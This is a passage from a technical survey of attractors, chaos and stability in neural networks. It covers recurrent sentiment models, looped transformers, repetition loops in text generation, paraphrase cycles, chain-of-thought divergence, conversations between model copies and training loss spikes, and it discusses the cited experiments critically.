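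Because the slowest eigenvalue is so close to 1, the lasting effect of a word x is approximately

r · (ℓ · B x),

where B x is the immediate change that the word makes to the state, ℓ (the left eigenvector) measures how much of this change enters the slowest pattern, and r (the right eigenvector) is the direction of that pattern in the state. The quantity in brackets is a single number. It had one sign for positive words, the opposite sign for negative words, and was close to zero for neutral ones. So the network does little more than count positive and negative words, although its individual neurons look inscrutable.

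This account explains the network's behavior rather than only describing it, because it makes predictions that could have failed. The fixed points should form a line that matches the direction the output layer reads. Without input, the state should quickly come to rest. Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and their lasting effects should point along the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues confirmed all four predictions and found similar results for nearly every network type and dataset they tested. Chytas and Singh did not test their concept attractors this way.

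The explanation is incomplete. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point was off by about 10% per step, and the errors accumulated, so a fully linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. Counting words also can't account for phrases such as "not bad", though handling these well would have improved accuracy little on these datasets. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and on the IMDB film reviews it beat all four recurrent networks.

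*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) filled part of this gap with an artificial task. In the task, "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with faster activity patterns that decayed after each modifier. Tasks with more than two classes need attractors that span more dimensions. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes.

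### Computing a Lyapunov spectrum

Fixed-point analysis holds the input constant, but Lyapunov exponents can describe a network while new input keeps arriving. A network whose state has N numbers has N exponents, one for each singular value of the product of Jacobians over many steps. Together they form the *Lyapunov spectrum*.

Computing the product directly does not work for long sequences. If every step doubles one direction and halves another, the two singular values differ by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ after 100 steps, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. The standard algorithm avoids this by tracking a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q. At each step it multiplies Q by the current Jacobian, then uses a *QR decomposition* to split the result into a new set of perpendicular unit vectors and an upper triangular matrix R. The diagonal entries of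 R record how much each vector stretched once the parts along the earlier vectors are removed. The i-th exponent is

λᵢ = average over steps of ln Rᵢᵢ.

The first vector turns towards the most stretched direction, as in power iteration. The second has to stay perpendicular to the first, so it turns towards the next most stretched direction, and so on.

In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) ran this algorithm on LSTMs for 100 steps with each of ten input sequences, which took about 4% as long as training. They trained 60 networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, varying the learning rate and dropout. The networks whose largest exponent was closest to zero tended to have the lowest loss on held-out text. For networks that predicted human movement from motion-capture data, the average exponent tracked the loss instead. The useful statistic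 therefore depends on the task, although Vogt and colleagues had expected this difference from the nature of the two tasks. They suggest using the spectrum early in training to choose settings, since its general shape appears within a few passes through the data. However, the largest exponent settles more slowly, and they did not test whether choosing settings this way gives better networks.

Lyapunov exponents are likely to be linked to learning because, as in untrained networks, gradients explode if the exponents are positive and vanish if they are negative. With a largest exponent of −0.1 per step, a gradient shrinks to about 0.005% of its size over 100 steps. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) concludes that the exponents determine the longest delay over which a network can learn. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic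 dynamics with RNNs*, use the same link to analyse training on chaotic data. A network needs a positive exponent to reproduce a chaotic signal, so exploding gradients are unavoidable in this task.

Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, tested the link by changing the exponents. The method adds the penalty

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²,

which pushes the k largest exponents towards zero. A network of 80 neurons had to repeat its input after a delay. Without the penalty, training worked reliably for delays of up to 20 steps, and with a short phase of penalised training beforehand, it worked for 40. In a harder task, the network had to report whether two earlier bits differed. Unaided networks fell to chance at a delay of 40. At a delay of 70, networks that received the penalty only before training were also at chance, but those that received it again during training exceeded 80% accuracy.

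Engelken also tried regularising the one-step Jacobians separately and did not get the same improvement. This fits the distinction between per-layer and whole-stack exponents, because a gradient propagated over many steps depends on how the stretching in successive steps aligns. Applying the penalty throughout training could harm performance, so having more exponents near zero is not always better.

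### Do looped transformers settle?

The same questions arise for looped transformers, and two open language models illustrate the main designs. Ouro-1.4B runs its full stack of 24 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two layers at the start, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two layers at the end. In training, it usually repeated the block about 32 times. Huginn also uses *input injection*, in which a matrix called the adapter combines the current state with the original input before each loop. Ouro receives the input only at the start.

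In 2026, *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* reported that Ouro is "mildly chaotic", while Huginn converges in every dimension. In both models, large expansion and large contraction nearly cancel. Ouro spreads this cancellation over 25 components. Its late layers stretch some directions more than others and its normalisation shrinks all directions alike, which together produce a wide range of Lyapunov exponents. In Huginn, the cancellation takes place entirely between the adapter and the first layer of the repeated block. Measurements of the largest exponent at eight checkpoints showed that Huginn's stable regime appeared early in training and lasted.

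Ouro normally runs for only four loops, so "chaotic" here means no more than that nearby states separate over the measured number of loops.

Other experiments support the importance of Huginn's adapter. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) rounded some of the weights to 4 bits and measured how often the rounded model agreed with the original. Rounding only the adapter reduced agreement to 10.5%, about the same as rounding the adapter and the repeated block together. In a looped version of Llama, rounding the adapter reduced agreement to 49.1% and rounding the block reduced it to 74.8%. The adapter has no residual connection around it, so an error there affects the entire state. This could explain the damage without Lyapunov exponents.

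Huginn's loops do not always shrink deviations in its state, which qualifies the claim that it converges everywhere. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that some pattern of deviation grew during the middle loops in nine of 64 of the model's own outputs, with eigenvalues up to about 1.25. The state can still settle later if other loops shrink the deviation again. An exponent averaged over all loops would not reveal this temporary growth.

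In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. They tested convergence by measuring each state's distance from the final one, rather than by computing exponents. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, whereas Ouro kept drifting. When the whole looped block settles, each of its layers settles into its own fixed state, so the activations follow the same closed path in every loop and the attention patterns stop changing.

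Long-run behaviour other than convergence to a fixed point is possible but seems rare. With no system prompt, about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn failed to reach a fixed point, and a long prompt that gave the model a persona raised this to 0.14%. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting trajectories. In a different looped transformer, *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) found a true cycle, in which the state nearly returned to its earlier value every four loops.

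### Why input injection matters

A loop that forgets its starting state is a problem if that state is the only place where the input enters. For example, take the rule

next h = 0.5 · h.

Every starting value ends at 0, so the result carries no information about the input. If the rule instead adds the input e at each step,

next h = 0.5 · h + e,

then h settles at 2e. It still forgets where it started, but the result depends on the input.

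*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyzes the general case with the *spectral radius* of the loop's Jacobian, which is its largest eigenvalue magnitude. Without input injection, a spectral radius below 1 at the fixed point makes the result independent of the input after many loops. If the radius is above 1, the model almost never reaches the fixed point. As an eigenvalue approaches 1, tiny changes in the weights can move the fixed point far, which makes training difficult.

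Blayney and colleagues tested how architecture affects stability in untrained 12-layer models. Every design was unstable without input injection. Most settled once it was added, but one that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation did not.

They then varied stability directly in a small, 140-million-parameter version of Parcae. Each loop multiplies the old state by a factor ρ, then adds the input and the layers' output. Training used about eight loops on average and at most 16. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions stayed equally good over far more loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training range. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Huginn with Ouro, because those two models differ in many other ways. However, it covers only one small architecture, and ρ describes only the linear part of the loop.

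Convergence guarantees that account for the nonlinear term can be much stricter than necessary. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) calculated that a loop with eight numbers would certainly converge if the strength of its nonlinear term was below 0.117. In simulations, the loop still settled when the strength was 0.25, and it wandered at 0.30 and above.

Input injection may also explain why settling is useful in Huginn even though recurrent networks learn best with exponents near zero. A recurrent network's state is its only record of earlier inputs, so it must not lose that information quickly, whereas Huginn receives the whole input again in each loop. This can't be the full explanation, because Tomihari and Karakida's best models also received the input repeatedly and still had a largest exponent near zero.

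### Models built to reach a fixed point

Some researchers now treat convergence as a design goal. *Parcae* derives stability conditions from a linearised version of the loop and builds them into the model. The resulting model learns up to 1.25 times faster than earlier looped models on the same data.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, go further with what they call Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector for each token. A second, usually smaller network then refines the proposal y₀ by solving

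y = G(y, y₀)

for the fixed point y. The solver stops when another application of G would change y by less than a set fraction, so the number of steps depends on the input. Training does not store the intermediate steps, which keeps memory use constant however many there are. A model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion that had trained on twice as much text. A version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples.

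The solver combines several earlier estimates to converge faster than simple repetition, but it can also find a fixed point that repels nearby states, despite the method's name. Whether the solution is an attractor depends on the eigenvalues of G at that point, as in the two-neuron example.

The number of solver steps is an appealing signal for monitoring because a model might need more steps to settle on unfamiliar or difficult inputs, but Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad did not test this. They found that the initial proposal moves so close to the fixed point during training that removing the solver afterwards reduces quality only slightly. As a model gets better at this, the number of steps can vary less between inputs.

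Convergence also explains less in a looped language model than in the sentiment networks, where one line of fixed points accounted for the response to every review. In Huginn or an Attractor Model, each text has its own fixed point, so finding it shows where the computation ends but not how the model reached its answer. A comparable explanation would have to show how the fixed point moves when a word in the text changes.

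### What carries over to ordinary transformers

Fixed-point finding does not work when an ordinary transformer's layers are treated as time steps, because a state that layer 12 leaves unchanged will generally change in layer 13. Eigenvalues also lose most of their predictive value, because each layer is applied only once. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, for example, it takes ten applications of the same layer to shrink a deviation to 35% of its size.

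The QR algorithm carries over better because it does not require the Jacobians to be equal. They differ from step to step in a recurrent network that receives changing input, and Engelken suggests treating deep feedforward networks the same way. With only a few dozen layers, however, the tracked vectors may not turn far enough towards the most stretched directions, so the result can depend on the starting vectors.

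Blayney and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones by measuring how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. Within a single loop, the spread changed from layer to layer in Ouro much as it does in an ordinary Llama model, and the looped version of Llama kept the pattern of the model it came from. Ouro shows this pattern even though it never settles, so the pattern is not evidence of stability.

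Perturbation tests are the easiest part of this analysis to apply to other models. Sussillo and Barak varied an input pulse to check their account of how a network switches memories, and the same kind of test works on any model, whether or not its layers repeat. Attractors are a more natural fit for generation over successive tokens, where the model applies the same rule at each step, and repetitive text is the obvious candidate for an attractor.

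## Experiments on generated text: repetition, divergence and lock-in

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach their length limit. These repetition loops are the best-understood dynamics of text generation, because the chance of leaving one can be calculated directly from the model's token scores. Researchers have also applied the concepts of attractors, basins and chaos to repeated paraphrasing, chains of reasoning, false statements and conversations between models. Some of this work measures the dynamics, while some relies mostly on analogy.

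### The chance of leaving a loop

A token's score is its *logit*, z. At temperature T, the sampler picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the model is in a loop, so that the top-scoring token continues the repetition, and only one other token has a realistic chance. If that rival's logit is lower by a gap Δ, then

chance of leaving = e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

When Δ is several times larger than T, the denominator is close to 1 and the chance is roughly e^(−Δ/T). With Δ = 2.33 and T = 0.5, it is e^(−4.66), or about 1 in 106. Halving the temperature to 0.25 squares this probability, to about 1 in 11,000. A real loop has many steps and many rival tokens, and their chances add up, but at low temperature most of the sum comes from the smallest gap in the loop.

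In physics, the same exponential describes how often a randomly jostled particle escapes from a well of depth Δ. Farid points out that this is an identity for loops, not just an analogy, because the sampler's probabilities have exactly the same form as those of a physical system at temperature T. But a particle has to climb out gradually, while a sampler can leave a loop in a single draw, and a loop gets deeper while the model is in it.

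### Loops in small models

Farid generated 320 tokens at temperature zero from each of 40 prompts, using GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, and the median loop was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. The logit gap grew as the loops went on, since each repetition makes the model assign a higher probability to repeating the text again. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap within a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth.

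The table converts these medians into chances of leaving the loop during one cycle, assuming that only one rival token at one step can break it. In real loops, other tokens and other steps can also break the loop, so the true chances are higher.

| Cycle | Median smallest gap | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.0006% | 0.07% | 1.1% |

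Most escapes therefore happen in the first few cycles. At low temperature, a loop that survives those will probably last until the length limit.

In most loops, a curve that levels off fitted the growth of the gap better than a straight line or a logarithm did. The median final gap was 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia. Farid attributes the levelling off to the hidden states settling into a repeating cycle of their own.

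Whether a loop can be permanent depends on whether the gap keeps growing. Farid proved that if the gap grew by a fixed amount per cycle, the model would have some chance of never leaving, at any temperature. If the gap levels off at a final value Δ, the model is certain to leave eventually, after a number of cycles that grows like e^(Δ/T). With Δ = 4.2 and one possible exit per cycle, that is about 1.2 million cycles at T = 0.3 and about 190 at T = 0.8. These loops are therefore attractors in the strict sense only at temperature zero. At higher temperatures they are metastable, and whether they look permanent depends on how much text the model writes.

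Farid also recovered each loop's gap from how its escape probability changed with temperature, with a median error of 6.9% in GPT-2 and 5.7% in Pythia. This test is limited because the escape probabilities came from the same logits as the gaps, so it mainly shows that the low-temperature approximation is good enough at realistic temperatures. Actual sampling is a more informative test, and the survival rates it produced were within 0.07 of the calculated ones in all 48 comparisons. When GPT-2 generated text freely from the start, 68% of its texts ended in a loop at T = 0.3, 27% at T = 0.5 and at most 6% at T = 0.7.

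Larger models had deeper loops. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1B, the final gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature at which a loop had a 50% chance of lasting 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. These models are all old and very small by current standards.

A newer reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, repeated itself without ever looping exactly. Farid gave it 18 school mathematics problems and up to 1,024 tokens for each. At T = 0.2 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. It reached the answer in 28% of attempts at T = 0.2, 61% at T = 0.6 and 22% at T = 1.0. The escape formula does not apply directly to this kind of repetition, because it has no fixed sequence of tokens from which to calculate a gap.

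### Three attempts to control repetition

Raising the temperature ends loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Farid counted a text as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95% of human samples did, and as incoherent if its perplexity under a second language model was higher than that of 90% of human samples. GPT-2 did best at T = 0.8, where 82% of its texts were neither repetitive nor incoherent. At T = 0.6 and T = 0.9, the share was below 25%.

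Farid then tried three controllers:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut the share of looping texts at T = 0.3 from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop at T = 0.5, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Adjusting the temperature continuously, based on how repetitive and how surprising the text was, found the good range from any starting temperature. It produced between 21% and 83% coherent texts, which was no real improvement on the best fixed temperature.

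Farid concludes that the controllers change the sampler's randomness, while the cause of the repetition is in the text the model has already written. The second controller deleted some of that text and still failed, which suggests that the passage before the loop already favoured repetition. Preventing a loop altogether would require an alarm before it starts. The section on monitors that read learned features covers such alarms.

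### Measuring repetition that is not exact

Comparing tokens can reveal an exact loop, but not a passage that returns to the same idea in new words. *Recurrence analysis* is a way to detect such returns from the model's internal states. It records the state at every token and marks each pair of tokens (i, j) whose states are close. If the states follow a similar path twice, the pairs (i, j), (i + 1, j + 1), (i + 2, j + 2) and so on are all marked and form a diagonal line in a plot of i against j. The *determinism* is the share of marked pairs that lie on such lines.

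Farid computed it from GPT-2's final hidden states, choosing the threshold so that 5% of all pairs counted as close. The median over ten prompts was 0.67 at T = 0.3, 0.32 at T = 0.9 and 0.17 at T = 1.6. In the example Farid plotted, the text looped at the lowest temperature, was coherent at the middle one and was incoherent at the highest. A more familiar measure, the evenness of the signal's frequency spectrum, had the same median at the two higher temperatures, so it could not distinguish coherent from incoherent text.

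Determinism does not measure how predictable the next token is, despite its name. Text generated at temperature zero can have low determinism if it never returns to an earlier passage. Determinism can also be high in harmless text, and Jaca and colleagues found regular stripes in recurrence plots when a model wrote numbered suggestions or filled in the same template several times. A monitor based on this measure would have to distinguish a well-organised list from the output of a model that is stuck.

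### Paraphrases that alternate

When a model paraphrases a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrases the result, seeing only the latest version each time, the state of the process is a single text. That text does not have to grow, so the state can return to an earlier value. The term "cycle" is therefore more exact here than in ordinary generation.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran 15 such rounds on 1,000 English sentences with eight models. The texts soon began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. In one example, a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard" in one round, "acts as a protection" in the next and "serves as a safeguard" again in the one after. They measured this with

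periodicity = 1 − (average edit distance between each text and the text two rounds earlier),

where the edit distance is the share of characters one has to change to turn one text into the other. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, a single paraphrase typically had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

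A text that stopped changing would also score highly, so the score alone does not prove alternation. Comparing all pairs of rounds gives better evidence. Even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did odd-numbered rounds, while neighbouring rounds differed more. The cycles are approximate, since scores of 0.6 to 0.9 mean that the wording still changes somewhat each time the cycle repeats.

Wang and colleagues argue that the texts alternate because paraphrasing is reversible. The previous text is always a valid paraphrase of the current one, and over the rounds the models became increasingly likely to return to it. If this is right, a model that must avoid both of the last two texts should fall into a three-step cycle, and it did. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text, also produced two-step cycles. Translating back and forth did too, but that task alternates between two languages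 by design.

The cycles persisted across changes of prompt, higher temperatures and switching between four models, which suggests that the models are biased towards the same wordings. They also partly persisted when Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round, with the score falling from 0.77 to 0.73 for synonyms and to 0.62 for swapped words. Returning after a disturbance distinguishes an attractor from a coincidence, so this is fairly direct evidence of an attractor. However, their procedure favoured cycles, because in each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Keeping a random candidate weakened the pattern.

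### Chaos when a model reads averaged tokens

Chaos requires arbitrarily small differences to keep growing, but ordinary generation rounds its result to a single token at every step. Jones (2026) removed this rounding in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Instead of choosing one token, Jones averaged the *embeddings* of all tokens (the vectors that represent them at the model's input), weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and gave the model that average as its next input. The model always read the same prompt followed by one such vector, so a fixed map took each vector to the next. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state was a vector of 896 numbers.

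The Jacobian of this loop has a simple structure:

Jacobian of the loop = (1/T) · C · J,

where J is the Jacobian of the network from its input vector to its final hidden state, and C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own probabilities. C is large if the model hesitates between tokens with very different embeddings. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then C/T is proportional to p(1 − p)/T. At T = 0.1, this factor is 2.5 for an exact tie but only 0.0005 for a logit gap of 1. The loop can therefore amplify small differences strongly near a tie, and barely responds to them where one token is clearly ahead. The exponential that makes repetition loops hard to leave is also responsible for this.

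Jones varied the temperature and added a steering vector that pushed the model towards philosophical text. In the region Jones mapped most finely, 30% of the settings gave a positive Lyapunov exponent and no cycle of up to 32 steps. In a random sample of these settings, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. At most of the other settings, the loop settled into repeating text. Both behaviours appeared in all three model families tested, with models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

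The route to chaos also matched the logistic map. As r increases in that map, the cycle length doubles repeatedly, and the intervals between doublings shrink by a ratio that approaches 4.669. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last ratio Jones measured was within 0.008% of this number. A computer-assisted proof established that one eight-step cycle exists and attracts nearby states.

This is strong evidence that a trained language model can be part of a chaotic system, but Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system. The result matters most for newer methods that feed averaged tokens back, because chaos makes their output hard to reproduce. In the smallest model, grouping the same requests into different batches, which changes only the rounding errors, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 periodic ones.

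### Is chain-of-thought reasoning chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues argue that ordinary generation is chaotic too, at least in *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature zero, made tiny random changes to the vectors that encode the prompt, and compared the runs.

About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical text. The nudge was still detectable in the hidden states, but the distance between them could shrink, and the finite-time exponent was negative. Eventually the nudge changed which token ranked highest. From then on the two runs had different text as input, and they quickly diverged.

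Jaca and colleagues also showed that attention carries the nudge forward. When they limited attention to a medium-sized window, the runs produced identical tokens until the nudged prompt was outside it, and they never separated. With a larger window that still included the prompt, the runs separated.

These experiments show sensitivity, but not the steady exponential growth that a Lyapunov exponent describes. Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves usually fit the distances poorly, and that the largest exponent has no robust overall estimate because tokens are discrete. One can still calculate a growth rate, but its value depends on the stretch of text used. If the distance jumps from 0.001 to 0.5 at a single token, the average logarithmic growth is 0.62 per token over ten tokens and 0.062 over a hundred.

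The rest of the evidence is also open to other explanations. The distances stay bounded, as chaos requires, but cosine distance cannot exceed 2 in any model. The recurrence plots contain many short diagonal lines, which are consistent with chaos but could equally come from a text that returns to a topic and then moves on. The nudges were about as small as the rounding steps of the model's 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding may have influenced when the runs separated. At T = 0.6, random sampling disrupted the last-layer pattern that the paper interprets as low-dimensional chaos, so the claim applies mainly to temperature zero.

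Farid lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones, but also writes that the exponent along generation has not been measured in language models. These statements are compatible because Jones obtained stable exponents for a modified loop, while Jaca and colleagues observed divergence in ordinary generation without obtaining a stable exponent. For ordinary text, the statement that the exponent is unmeasured is therefore the better guide, and "chaotic" remains an analogy. The *first-divergence time*, the number of tokens before two runs choose different ones, does suit discrete text, and Jaca and colleagues recommend it as the more robust measure.

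### Do false statements lock a model in?

A model that has begun a false statement often goes on to elaborate it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) explains this by proposing that false answers have a basin of attraction that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times and incorrectly 17 times, with wrong answers such as Yangon, the former capital. The prompt was identical every time, so only the random draws can explain the difference.

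For 23 of 25 prompts, the model's predictions in correct and false runs separated immediately after the first generated token. Akarlar takes this as a sign of early commitment. But for a prompt like the one about Myanmar, the first token already begins the answer, so we would expect the predictions to separate immediately.

The main experiment used *activation patching*, which copies an internal vector from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Akarlar paired correct and false runs of the same prompt, replaced the latest token's residual-stream vector at one layer with the one from the paired run, and let the model continue. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer in each direction, three for each of eight prompts.

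| | False run becomes correct | Correct run becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| Most effective layer | 33.3% | 87.5% |

Akarlar sees this asymmetry as the mark of a stable false basin, but base rates could also produce it. When Akarlar sampled again without a patch, 10.4% of the answers were correct. A patch that carried no information and in effect just made the model start over would therefore correct about 10% of the false runs and could ruin up to 90% of the correct ones. Patches from unrelated prompts corrected 12.5% of false runs, but Akarlar does not report how often such patches ruined correct runs. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the 68.5% is due to the false content of the patch.

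The correction rates are also noisy. In three separate series, the same patch at layer 20, just after the first token, corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of the false runs. Patching four tokens in a row raised the rate in the third series to 33.3%, and Akarlar concludes that leaving the false basin takes sustained intervention. But a single patch at layer 24 had reached the same rate. Akarlar acknowledges that the best-layer results are exploratory, because the analysis does not correct for having tried 28 layers.

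Persistence does not require an attractor in the residual stream either. A patch changes one internal vector but leaves the first token in the text, where the model continues to read it. A model that produces consistent text will tend to stick with "Yangon" once it has written it, just as it will stick with a correct answer. Demonstrating an attractor would require nudging false runs slightly in many directions and showing that they return to their previous course. One could also track, token by token, how much more probable the model makes the false continuation than the true one. The growing logit gap in repetition loops is this kind of evidence.

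Akarlar also used the model's state before it wrote anything to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false answer. The predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rates across all prompts, but the correlation was not statistically significant within any of the three largest categories, which include questions about invented people and places. The state seems mostly to reflect the kind of prompt. The section on detection tests covers detectors built on whole trajectories.

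### Conversations between copies of a model

Two copies of a model that talk to each other also form a feedback loop. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in such conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude, and finally to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies. This resembles the self-reinforcement in repetition loops, but nobody has measured a counterpart to the logit gap.

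Models other than Claude Opus 4 also show this drift. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let copies of six models from different companies exchange 60 messages, and several of the models converged on the same theme. After the dialogues, the models gave safe responses more often on safety tests, and those that had reached the "bliss" state gave the most aligned answers overall.

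Ko and Geiping studied more structured conversations, in which two models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They used a separate text-embedding model to turn each message into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach. When copies of one model debated each other, the conversations started out similar for all models and then moved to regions of this vector space characteristic of each model. Claude Haiku, for instance, tended to comment on the conversation itself. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, as did discussions without assigned sides. No common theme like "spiritual bliss" dominated, so the end state seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

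Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like" and say that they use the term by analogy. Their main measure of separation cannot support more than that. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the first model's own spread, W. If V is the other model's spread and D the distance between the centres of the two groups, the score equals

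(W + V + D²) / W.

This cannot be less than 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but four of their eight models score below 2. However, their plots show the groups in different places, so the models probably do have distinct styles.

In debates between different models, some models shifted further towards their partners than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano ended up 67% of the way from its usual end point to its partner's, compared with 27% for Claude Haiku. Part of this pull could be a statistical artefact, because a model's usual end point varies by chance and Ko and Geiping use it to calculate both the shift and the line along which they measure that shift. Some apparent pull would therefore remain even if the partner had no influence, and it would be largest for models whose conversations vary most.

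The judge model's ratings of individual messages independently support the view that the influence is real, because other models commented on the conversation more often when they debated Claude Haiku. But influence between partners is not evidence of a basin. Testing for a basin would require starting copies of one model from very different openings to check whether their conversations become more alike from turn to turn, then interrupting a conversation with an unrelated message to see whether it returns to its earlier course.

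## Small-scale experiments on why training becomes unstable

As the weights change during training, the usual sign of instability is a *loss spike*, a sudden jump in the training loss that may subside after a few hundred steps or persist. The theory starts from a case with an exact stability limit, and experiments on small networks show how far that limit applies in practice.

### The stability limit

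Suppose a network has one weight θ and the loss is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so gradient descent with step size η gives

next θ = θ − η · λθ = (1 − ηλ) · θ.

In gradient descent on a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature, so the error grows once ηλ exceeds 2. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, and the error changes sign and halves at each step. A curvature of 20 gives a factor of −1, and the error changes sign but stays the same size. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and the error grows 117-fold in fifty steps.

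With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the *Hessian*. Near a minimum, the error along each of its eigenvectors evolves separately, with λ equal to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

### Why sharpness stays near the limit

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts how Cohen and colleagues discovered in 2021 that the sharpness rises to this limit, 2/η, during successful training with a fixed step size and all the data in every step. They called this rise *progressive sharpening*. The sharpness then hovers near 2/η, while the loss oscillates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They found this behavior, called the edge of stability, across architectures, datasets and loss functions. It is unrelated to the edge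 of chaos in untrained networks.

Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the weights do not fly apart. Farid restates their explanation as a map with two variables, which in slightly simplified form is

next q = (1 − ηλ) · q
next λ = λ + η · (α − b · q²).

Here q is the displacement along the sharpest direction, α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and b is a positive number that depends on how quickly the sharpness varies from place to place. While λ is below 2/η, q shrinks and λ rises. When λ is above 2/η, q grows, and once q² exceeds α/b, λ falls again. This feedback is called *self-stabilization*.

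The correction arrives late if q is tiny when λ crosses the limit. If q has to grow by a factor G before it matters, these equations give an overshoot in λ of roughly √(2α · ln G). Starting with a larger wobble that reduces G from a million to a thousand would cut the overshoot by 29%. *Edge Flow* (2026), a continuous-time model of this regime, shows the same effect on a small three-layer network, where a larger initial wobble reduced both the overshoot and the loss spike. Smaller integration steps also suppressed the spike. Both results suggest remedies for real training, such as adding a little noise along the sharpest direction, but only small-scale tests support them so far.

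### A loss spike with two weights

Farid uses a model that Lewkowycz and colleagues introduced in 2020 to show a complete spike. Two weights have to multiply to 1, and the loss is

½ · (w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest, at 2, where the two weights are equal. With η = 0.95, the stability limit is 2/0.95, or 2.11. Starting from (1.6, 0.4), gradient descent goes as follows:

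| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |

The loss rises tenfold within two steps, then collapses, and the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01.

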